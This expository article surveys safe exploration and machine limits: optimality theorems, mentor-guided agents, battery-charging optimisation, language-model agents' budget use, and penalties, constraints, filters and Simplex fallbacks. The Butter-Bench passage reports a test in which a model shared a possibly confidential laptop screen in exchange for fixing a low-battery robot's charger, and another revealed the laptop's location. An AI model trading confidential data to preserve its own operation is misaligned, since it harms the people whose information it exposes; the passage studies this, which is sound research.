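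Theories of reinforcement learning usually exclude fatal mistakes by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption.

Cohen and his co-authors studied asymptotically optimal agents, which, in any environment that follows computable rules, eventually do as well as possible from their current situation. This is a low standard, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows. The researchers proved that, in dangerous environments, even these agents end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

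The proof has two steps. First, an agent that is optimal in every environment must repeat every possible course of action without end. Suppose a robot runs its motors at full power for ten minutes on five occasions, gains nothing, and never does it again. Imagine a second world that is identical except that a sixth run would bring the maximum reward forever. The robot's experience is the same in both worlds, so it also stops after five runs in the second, where it misses the reward and is therefore not optimal.

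Second, repeated risks add up. If each full-power run has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 100 runs is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. The robot can avoid eventual destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its ability to act.

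The theorem depends on two main assumptions:

- The agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance.
- The real environment offers no way to obtain nearly the maximum reward forever. The paper calls this the No Heaven assumption. An agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring, since nothing better would be left to find.

Dropping the No Heaven assumption does not help much. Cohen and colleagues discuss three existing asymptotically optimal agents that all keep trying everything even if a heaven exists.

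A weaker standard of optimality, which requires the agent's shortfall to disappear only on average over time, helps a little. Under this standard, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent's survival if opportunities for destruction are occasional and don't keep making up a fixed share of its time.

Giving up the guarantee of optimality helps more. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these as it learns, and explores only when it expects to gain more than it loses. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 has fallen to about 1%. Trying it again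 then has an expected value of less than 0.46, so the agent stops.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but the agent may miss something better, and its caution depends on the probabilities it starts with. A robot that begins nearly certain that its motors can't burn out will not be careful with them.

The theorem rules out an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world and is guaranteed both to find the best behaviour eventually and to stay intact. It concerns unlimited time and gives no estimate of how long an agent will last. It also does not apply to the walking policies on the Go2, which were not designed to be optimal in every possible world.

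### Going only where there is a way back

An agent can avoid any situation it might not be able to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this with someone learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first flies low enough to land safely if the motor stops.

In their method, the user chooses a safety level, such as 98%. An exploration plan counts as safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its starting point with at least that probability. The definition applies to whole plans rather than to individual places because a place may be safe to visit once but not a hundred times. Similarly, a motor may survive one minute at a high temperature but not a hundred hours.

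The agent must also know which way back to take. Suppose one of two paths leads home, the other is a dead end, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A way back certainly exists, but an agent that sets out has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Finding every plan that meets this definition takes too much computing in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that is easier to calculate. The program works with the average of all the worlds the agent considers possible and subtracts a penalty wherever they differ. It first finds the best way home from each place, then chooses the exploration plan that should reveal the most while meeting the safety level. It repeats both calculations after every move. The penalty can make the test too cautious, and in one example it doubled the estimated risk.

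They tested the method on a simulated rover, using real height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty in its map in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
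| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the other rovers, those that took more risk learned more. With a requirement of 100%, safe exploration was impossible.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the idea with SafeOpt's method of expanding from a safe starting point. The combined method takes less computing than Moldovan and Abbeel's, and the paper also tests it on a rover exploring an unknown map.

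These methods work better for avoiding dangerous slopes than for keeping a motor from overheating. The Mars rover could measure slopes from a distance, and its designers had told it which ones it could climb. A robot can't observe what 100 °C does to its motor's insulation until the motor reaches that temperature. It may also return to its charger with damage that no sensor detects, and these methods would count that trip as a success.

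### Asking someone who knows

An agent can learn about a danger without facing it if someone else already knows about it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. The agent should become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less often over time.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the agent can't use the right action in one section to work out the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but together they make a catastrophe nearly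 certain.

The outlook is better if the mentor follows a rule simple enough for standard methods to learn. The researchers also assume that advice carries over between similar situations, and that the extra risk of reusing it grows at most in proportion to how different they are. The agent then works as follows:

1. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose an action.
2. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action.
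3. If that situation is close enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and remembers the answer.
4. It also asks at random now and then, to keep improving the learning algorithm.

The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake small. An agent that will run longer uses a stricter definition of "close enough". As a result, the agent's total extra risk over a run, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero as the run gets longer. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero.

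The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even when some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The agent does not need to know beforehand which actions are dangerous.

The drawback is the number of questions the agent has to ask. Over T steps, it grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of values that describe a situation. With one value, such as a single temperature, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constant factors. With the temperatures of all twelve of the Go2's motors, it would ask about 590,000, which means asking on more than half of its steps.

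The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to always recognising when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples to reduce the number of questions.

Cohen and colleagues designed a similar agent, called Mentee, that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that the chance of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

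In experiments, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee gave the mentor control on about 7% of steps. Its guarantee covers only exploration, so it could still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken predictions.

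The mentor in this test already had a map of the traps. A robot's supervisor can help in the same way only if they know what its motors can withstand, for example from a datasheet. If nobody has ever tested the motors, no supervisor can give this help.

### Failures in simulation and limits in demonstrations

A simulated robot can fail as often as necessary, so a program can learn from these failures to predict real ones. For each state and action, a neural network estimates the chance that a failure will follow. Its training target is 1 if the robot fails immediately. Otherwise, the target is the network's own estimate for the next state and action, multiplied by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a failure that is sure to happen in ten steps gets an estimate of about 0.90, and one that is sure to happen in a hundred steps gets about 0.37. The real robot rejects any action whose estimate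 is above a chosen threshold.

This can work well for falls. A simulator calculates them from gravity, the robot's shape and its contact with the ground, so nobody has to specify every posture that leads to one. But the predictor is only as accurate as the simulator, and it could miss falls on a floor more slippery than the simulated one.

Burnt-out motors are harder to simulate, because a designer has to set the temperature at which the motor fails in the simulation. If that temperature is too high, the network may learn to predict the simulated failures perfectly and still let the robot destroy its motor. Training on more simulated failures would not correct the mistake.

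A robot can also infer a limit by watching people who respect it, a method researchers call constraint inference. Given the people's goal, the robot calculates how they would probably behave if nothing were forbidden. It then looks for a rule that would explain why they behave differently.

Suppose a robot's operators want to reach the next floor quickly and can use a staircase or a slower ramp. Without any restriction, the program predicts that they will choose the stairs 80% of the time. With a heavy load, however, they use the ramp on all ten trips. The chance of this is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, if there is no restriction, but it is certain if the rule is "no stairs with a heavy load". The ten trips are therefore strong evidence for a rule of this kind, and the robot can follow it without ever having overheated on the stairs.

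The operators may have had another reason, such as noise, which their choices alone would not reveal. Careful people also stay well inside a limit. If they always stop at 70 °C because that is the limit in a manual, the robot learns that figure but not what happens at 90 °C.

People may avoid some dangers without knowing about them. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may never perform some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar. The mentor might not recognise the danger if a robot tried one. A robot that copies people closely benefits from this accidental caution, but one that looks for better methods may lose it.

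### Sharing the failures among many machines

A group of machines of the same type can find a limit that a single machine can't, because some of them can fail while the others use the result. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* to find ways to charge a battery quickly without wearing it out too soon.

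The researchers considered 224 ways of charging a lithium-ion cell from empty to 80% in ten minutes. Each way used four currents in turn, which each added a fifth of the cell's capacity. They chose the first three currents, and the ten-minute total determined the fourth.

Testing one cell until its capacity fell below 80% of nominal took about 40 days. The equipment could test 48 cells at a time, so testing every charging method three times would have taken about 560 days. Attia and colleagues reduced this to 16 days by shortening the tests and choosing them more carefully.

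Each test lasted only 100 cycles, or about four days. A program then predicted the cell's full lifetime from small changes in its voltage and capacity, much as in earlier work by Severson and colleagues. The program had learned these warning signs from 41 cells that researchers had already worn out.

After each round, Bayesian optimisation chose the next 48 tests, favouring charging methods with promising or uncertain estimates. It used each result to improve the estimates for similar methods. After four rounds and 185 usable tests, the researchers had not tried 117 of the 224 methods, because these were expected to perform poorly.

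To check the results, they tested nine charging methods, running five new cells to the end of their lives with each. The predicted ranking was close to the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Cells charged with the program's three top-rated methods lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for cells charged with four methods based on earlier research.

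The top three methods were also unexpected because they kept the current nearly constant. Battery researchers usually recommend lowering the current as a cell charges, to stop metallic lithium from building up on one of the electrodes. Attia and colleagues suggest that heat may have been the more important cause of wear in these cells.

The predictions were often too high, probably because the new cells had aged longer in storage than the 41 used to train the program. This error did not change the ranking, but a robot that relied on the predicted number of cycles would have overestimated its battery's life. The results also apply only to one type of cell at one surrounding temperature, and another battery might need a different charging method.

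Such short tests would not work for failures that come without warning, but a large group of robots could still share the risk. If 1,000 robots each make 30 climbs, they complete the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. At a true risk of 1 in 10,000, the owner would lose about three robots to burned-out motors and learn roughly how dangerous the climb is. A single robot would probably fail before finishing the same test.

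Data from a group of machines show how tolerances vary, but not the exact tolerance of each machine. Units of the same design can differ, as the Razor chips did, so a limit that protects nearly all of them will stop most of them earlier than necessary.

A limit that gives no warning and allows no second attempt has to come from outside the individual machine. Attia and colleagues wore out 45 cells in the final check, in addition to the 41 on which the predictions were based. The result came too late for those cells, but a charger can apply it to the next cell of the same type from its first day.

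## Do language-model agents keep to their budgets?

Language-model agents don't reliably keep to a budget on their own. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they underestimated how much work was left, used too much of their budget on easy questions, and gave up on hard ones they had the budget to answer. Software can enforce a budget by stopping the model, but some of the tasks it stops would have succeeded.

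A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program turns the model into an agent by sending it a task and a list of tools, such as a web search. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues the text until it gives an answer.

### What an agent can run out of

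The essential variables of a language-model agent are tokens, money, time and space in its context window, which is the most text the model can process at once. If the model controls a robot, battery charge is another. The size of the context window is a property of the model, so it resembles a tolerance. A budget is a limit somebody has chosen, and exceeding it doesn't harm the model, but the owner has to pay.

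Costs build up quickly because the model processes the whole history at every call. If the history starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call, the tenth call processes 10,000 tokens and all ten process a total of 55,000. Providers charge less for text they have just processed, but a long history still adds to the bill. Costs are also hard to predict. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the same coding task can use thirty times as many tokens in one run as in another.

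A language model does not sense its resource use directly. It could in principle estimate the length of the text in its context, but that text contains no price, elapsed time or battery reading unless the surrounding program adds one.

### Can a model predict how much it will write?

A model's internal activity contains some information about how long its answer will be. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts this length from the activity, applied to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary-language tasks, the probe's error was between 57% and 88% of a statistical baseline's. When a model wrote "Wait", which often means it is about to reconsider, the predicted length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Shifting one model's activity in the direction the probe had found made its answers to maths problems longer, and shifting it the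 other way made them shorter.

Another tool, *Fuel Gauge* (2026), estimates the length of a model's reasoning before it begins. It relies on models' tendency to reason longer about harder questions.

Both methods measure the model from outside. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*BAGEN*, 2026) tested whether agents can make such estimates themselves. They ran five models on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to a given step, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or declare the task impossible.

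Success at a task did not guarantee good estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most software repairs, 71.9%, but its estimated range contained the true figure only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and its range contained the true figure 44.3% of the time. On every kind of task, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them.

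The models were also late to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run as soon as the model rated the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

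Training helped a small model judge whether it could finish a puzzle, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. But the ranges it predicted for its resource use still missed the actual amount more than half the time. In further tests, little of what models learned on one task carried over to another.

### Does it help to tell an agent its budget?

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The researchers, most of them at Google, set separate limits on searches and page visits. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro that was not told its limits made about 14 searches per question, whether it was allowed 30 or 100.

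A Budget Tracker gives the model advice at the start on how to use budgets of different sizes. After each tool result, it also reports how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. With 100 calls of each kind allowed, accuracy on one set of questions rose with the tracker from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

When allowed ten calls of each kind, the Gemini agent with the tracker answered 12.8% of questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question. The agent without the tracker was roughly as accurate when allowed 100 calls, but cost 9.9 cents per question. With ten calls and no tracker, it answered 10.3% correctly at 5.2 cents. The tracker therefore made the agent spend more under the same ten-call limit, and at least part of the improvement in accuracy probably came from the extra searching.

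Other agents hardly responded to a stated budget. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a budget and a price list, on which a local search cost 18 units, reading a document 22 and a deep-research tool 260. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. GPT-5.4, by contrast, never used deep research on the 115 questions that required it, and gave up on 45 of them for lack of evidence. When the researchers raised its budget in a separate test from below the price of the expensive option to above it, GPT-5.4 went from never choosing that option to choosing it 3% of the time.

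Nabi and colleagues included a placebo in a stricter test of how announcing a budget affects an agent. Their agent, based on an open model with 30 billion parameters, had to repair short programs. In some runs, software stopped it at 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. In these capped runs, the agent received either a sentence stating the budget, an unrelated sentence of similar length as the placebo, or no extra sentence. The table shows the results for 136 tasks, each run four times under every condition.

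| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no extra sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no extra sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Agents told their budget scored 4.4 points higher than agents given no extra sentence, but agents given an unrelated sentence as a placebo scored higher still. The difference between the two sentences was small enough to be due to chance. A running countdown of the remaining tokens didn't help either. Agents with a countdown solved 58.0% of the tasks, compared with 58.7% for those that received an unrelated message at each turn.

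The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. An agent with enough tokens for two attempts has little to plan, while one with ten or more searches can decide how to use them. Calls are also easier to count than tokens, which is why Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their test with a limit on turns. But Liu and colleagues compared their tracker with no added text, so part of their two-point gain may have come from the advice, or simply from the extra text.

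### What a hard cap adds

The cap in Nabi and colleagues' experiment lowered the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth. Most of the saving came from runs that were failing anyway. Without the cap, about 144 of the 544 runs failed, and 136 runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. The cap ended such runs early, along with others that would have succeeded on a later attempt. On a smaller set of programs, agents solved 63.0% of tasks with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four.

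A token cap lowers accuracy more when it interrupts a long chain of reasoning. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4-reasoning, a model trained to reason at length, scored 72% on basic maths with about 6,000 tokens per answer. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, its score fell to 53%. The ordinary Phi-4 model scored 79% with fewer than 400 tokens, so these problems did not require long reasoning.

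Enforcing a cap exactly is difficult because nobody knows how many tokens a call will use until the model has finished writing. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, therefore recommends reserving a cautious estimate before each call. Nabi and colleagues' software reserved 512 tokens for every reply. Suppose an agent with a cap of 1,532 tokens has used 700, and its next call will process another 450. Adding the reserve brings the total to 1,662, so the software blocks the call, even if the reply would have needed only 200 tokens. Like the margin below a motor's temperature limit, the reserve prevents overruns but leaves some capacity unused.

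OpenAI and Anthropic also offer spending limits for a customer's whole organisation or workspace. Like a hardware cutoff, these limits don't depend on what the model writes. However, a cap applies equally to a hopeless run and one that is close to success. An agent that could tell them apart would stop the first early and ask for more money to finish the second. The estimates that Lin and colleagues collected are too optimistic to replace a cap, but software could use them to end some failing runs before they reach the cap.

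### Holding a quantity near a target

A token budget only runs down, whereas a temperature or battery charge has to stay within a range. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can hold such a quantity steady, using a text-only version of the homeostatic tasks used with reinforcement-learning agents.

At each of 100 steps, the model read the current level and chose how much to add. The level then changed at random, slightly more often down than up. The model earned one point for each unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. The program showed the model these scores and the full history at every step. The researchers ran each test 10 times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10 times with GPT-4o mini.

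Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well but then let one grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both steady for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it raised the amount it added by five units at almost every step, up to 325 in a single step, and finished 10,978 units above the target. By then it was gaining about 300 points a step for adding units and losing about 110,000 for exceeding the target.

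Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once a model started doing this, it usually did not recover. The histories were far too short to fill the context window, so a full window can't explain the failures. The researchers suggest that the models may have continued the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, but they did not test this explanation. The points for adding may also have encouraged the models to add more, although the penalty was far larger.

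These were small models from 2024, so the failures may not occur in current ones. Both models had an exact reading and a stated target at every step and still failed, so this information is not always enough.

### A robot with a low battery

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) from the company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. Each model had tools to drive, take photographs, read a map, send messages, check the battery and return to the charger. Each model attempted six tasks five times each, including finding a package and delivering butter to someone who had moved from their desk.

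In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40% of the attempts, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37%, GPT-5 completed 30% and Grok 4 completed 23%. Three people who controlled the robot through the same tools averaged 95%. The robot started every task with enough charge, so these scores don't measure how well the models manage a battery.

During development, the robot's battery was running low and its charging dock had malfunctioned, but the program kept sending Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same instruction to dock. At first the model reported a charge of 19% and sensibly recommended that a person check the dock. After more than twenty failed attempts, it was producing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. The same battery readings kept appearing in this text, so the model may have been copying old figures instead of checking again.

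The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. A simple cap, such as stopping after three docking attempts and alerting a person, could also have prevented the episode.

Sharrock and colleagues later created a similar situation on purpose. They made models believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information from an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have recognised the contents as confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. Neither response shows that the low battery influenced the model.

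The robot also had physical limits that the models did not know about. In early tests, a model tried to drive it down a flight of stairs, and stopped only after the researchers explained that the robot had wheels. Sharrock and colleagues argue that nobody could list every such constraint for a more complex robot, so models will have to learn their own limitations. But even a model that knew stairs were dangerous once drove the robot over the edge, because it misjudged a movement while getting closer to photograph them as a warning.

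## Should a limit be a penalty, a constraint or a cutoff?

A machine may cross a limit even when it has information about it, as a language model did when it drove its robot off a staircase. Designers therefore have to decide how firmly to enforce each limit. A penalty is enough if exceeding the limit slightly does only slight harm. If one mistake can destroy the machine, it needs a mechanism that enforces the limit while it runs, and the last resort should be a cutoff. Between penalties and cutoffs, designers can use constraints that hold on average, filters that correct individual commands, and switches that hand control to a simpler program.

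### Penalties

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per second for its task and loses 0.02 points per second for each degree above its temperature limit. At 10 degrees over the limit, it still earns a net 0.8 points per second. If its only alternative is to stop and earn nothing, it gains by continuing until the motor is 50 degrees over. If it could earn 0.9 points per second by working more slowly at a safe temperature, it would choose that over running 10 degrees too hot. Doubling the task reward, with the penalty unchanged, would raise the 50-degree threshold to 100 degrees.

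A penalty doesn't guarantee that a robot will stay within a limit once it is running. Designers also have to train a policy with a given penalty weight to find out how hot the motors will get. Ségas and colleagues tried three weights in simulation on a Go2 robot carrying 5 kg. The hottest motor was heading for 72 °C with a weight of 0.2 and 67 °C with 0.3. A weight of 0.1 did no better than a plain penalty on torque, which led to 80 °C. They chose 0.2 because 0.3 made the robot follow its commanded speed less accurately on stairs, rough ground and downhill slopes.

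A penalty weight that suits one machine may not suit another. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties, constraints and filters on simulated machines. When they cut the penalty to a tenth of its usual weight, quadrotors (aircraft with four rotors) stayed safe, but a cart balancing a pole broke its limits in 26% of episodes on one task and 56% on another. At ten times the usual weight, the cart was safe, but the quadrotors' scores fell by 44% to 61%.

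Sometimes no weight gives the right result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small mathematical example. The aim is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best answer is x = π/6. A penalty replaces this problem with minimising

cos x + c sin x

where c is the weight. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is zero but cos x is as large as it can be. A compromise always scores worse than one of the two extremes, so no weight leads to π/6.

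Ramirez and his co-authors also object that a penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, while raising a limit from 80 to 90 °C is plain to see. They accept penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold. Heat partly fits that description, because electronics age at every temperature. A mild penalty can represent this gradual aging, but it is a poor way to represent the temperature at which a winding burns out.

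### Two rules in balance

Weighing two rules against each other can also leave a machine doing nothing useful. In Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), people on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Speedy has to obey orders and protect itself, and orders normally come first. But its makers strengthened its self-protection because it was so expensive, and the order was a casual one. The danger increases as Speedy approaches the pool. At a certain distance the two rules balance, and Speedy circles the pool without reaching it.

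Suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 1, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 20/d, where d is the distance to the pool in metres. The two balance at 20 metres. Doubling the weight of the order moves the balance point to 10 metres, but Speedy still doesn't reach the pool. In the story, the men put a harmful acid in Speedy's way to drive it back, but it settles into a new path. It returns to normal only when one of them walks into danger, because the rule about protecting humans overrides the other two.

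Wan and colleagues trained one policy to climb stairs and slopes and to keep its motors cool, but it ended up standing still. A similar balance may explain this, because climbing heats the motors.

Strict ranking avoids trade-offs between rules by comparing options on the most important rule first and using the next rule only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every completely safe one. No single reward number can represent this preference. For instance, if burning out a motor carries a penalty of a million points, a gain of 10 points outweighs any risk below 1 in 100,000.

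Taken literally, the axiom would keep a robot on its charger forever if every job carried a slight risk and resting carried none. Some versions therefore treat small differences in risk as ties. A robot that ignores risks of up to 1 in 10,000 per job can work, but over 10,000 jobs at that level of risk, its chance of at least one failure is 63%.

*LexiSafe* (2026) ranks several safety costs. Its agents learned from recorded data to reduce the first cost, then the second, and only then to increase their reward. They followed this order whether crashes or speeding came first. An ordinary weighted sum needed careful tuning for each task. In both cases the agent still has to estimate the risk correctly, and ranking can't correct an estimate that is too low.

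### Constraints that hold on average

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states an allowance, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected violations within it. A common method gives each violation a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and adjusts the price during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(v − d))

Here v is the measured rate of violations, d is the allowed rate, and η sets how quickly the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when v is above d and falls when v is below d.

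Suppose a robot can take a hot route that earns 10 points and always overheats a motor, or a cool route that earns 4. The allowance is one overheated trip in ten, η is 1, and the penalty for overheating starts at 0. Each hot trip raises the penalty by 0.9, and each cool trip lowers it by 0.1. The hot route is the better choice while the penalty is below 6, so the robot overheats on its first seven trips, raising the penalty to 6.3. After that, it takes the hot route about once in ten trips and averages 4.6 points per trip.

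With a constraint, the designer sets the allowance directly and the training program adjusts the penalty weight, called the multiplier. In a classification test with a required level of 70%, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed penalty weights. None came within one percentage point of the target, though a finer search might have found one that did. When they used the same 20 values for η and let training adjust the multiplier, 15 reached the target. A multiplier that keeps rising is also a useful sign that the agent may be unable to meet the constraint.

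But the robot meets this constraint while still overheating a motor every ten trips. A budget for the expected cost of an episode has the same weakness. An average over time doesn't protect the motor either. If a motor is allowed above its limit for 1% of a ten-hour shift, it could spend all six minutes there in one stretch.

A policy that rarely violates limits on average can still do so in a much larger share of episodes. Kushwaha and Biron allowed violations on 1% of time steps. On the two cart tasks, the trained policies had violations on only 0.1% and 0.3% of steps, but 3.6% and 9.6% of episodes contained a violation of one of the main limits.

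The multiplier can also fail to settle, and training may then end with a policy that exceeds the limit even on average. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested agents that choose how long to wait before the next control update. On a simulated quadrotor, agents trained with a multiplier had a violation rate of 35% in the best saved version and 59% in the final one. There were no violations when software overrode unsafe choices before they took effect. *FAITH* (2026) points out that penalties and multipliers both make safety and performance compete during training, so an update that improves one can worsen the other.

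### Correcting each command

A safety filter checks every command that the policy sends to the motors. If a command would break the control barrier condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that meets the condition.

Müller and colleagues used this condition only as a penalty for Olaf's neck, so the policy could still command too much torque and receive less reward. At 80 °C, a filter enforcing the condition would reduce a commanded torque of 3 to about 1.9 but leave a command of 1.5 unchanged. At 70 °C, it would allow the full 3.

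If the condition holds at every moment, the motor never passes its limit. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the heat model and the thermometer, and on the motor's ability to carry out the corrected command. Suppose the policy always asks for more torque than the filter allows. The filter can compensate for most of an error in the heat model, because it reduces the torque further as the motor warms. If the motor produces 10% more heat than the model predicts, the equations put its final temperature at 80.4 °C. The filter can compensate for hardly any of an error in the thermometer, so if the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the motor settles at 84.4 °C.

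A filter also protects only what its designer included. Cutting the neck torque to 1.9 protects the motor, but the head may sink. With one of the two learning algorithms tested, Kushwaha and Biron's filtered policies never broke a protected limit on the cart and quadrotor tasks in normal conditions. On the two hardest quadrotor tasks, however, the same policies broke unprotected limits, such as speed and tilt, on 6.3% and 12.6% of time steps. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for these limits reduced both figures to zero and lowered the scores by 2% and 4%.

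Other failures were harder to fix. These two quadrotors sank below their minimum height in every episode when the researchers made them 5% heavier. The simulated thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of that. Giving the filter the simulator's own equations for the aircraft at its normal weight didn't help. In another task, a robot had to turn before it could push away from a wall. The filter looked only one step ahead, and 26% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16% for a multiplier without a filter.

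The filter's model also has to be accurate for the actions the policy will take. Kushwaha and Biron first fitted their models to data from a controller whose actions varied little. They added a safety margin meant to cover 95% of the models' errors, but for some trained policies it covered as little as 3%. Collecting data with more varied actions raised typical coverage for quadrotors to between 88% and 96%.

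A filter can be useful without a formal guarantee. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a neural-network filter greatly reduced violations during training on simulated driving tasks.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller when letting it continue becomes too risky. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple one that engineers have verified serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between them.

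*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove that a faster one does. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add to or change them, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

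It may be impossible to tell whether a command to a robot is the right one. Sha's solution is to allow the command if the simple controller could still recover from the state it leads to. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with complex software for normal flight and a second controller that uses simpler control laws from the older 747. In normal operation, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle.

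The simple controller doesn't have to be able to do the task, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. If a humanoid is overheating, the controller might only sit it down. Suppose the knee motor's limit is 86 °C, sitting down warms the motor by up to 6 °C, and the sensor may read 2 °C too low. The monitor then has to hand over control by the time the sensor reads 78 °C, so that the motor stays within its limit while the robot sits down.

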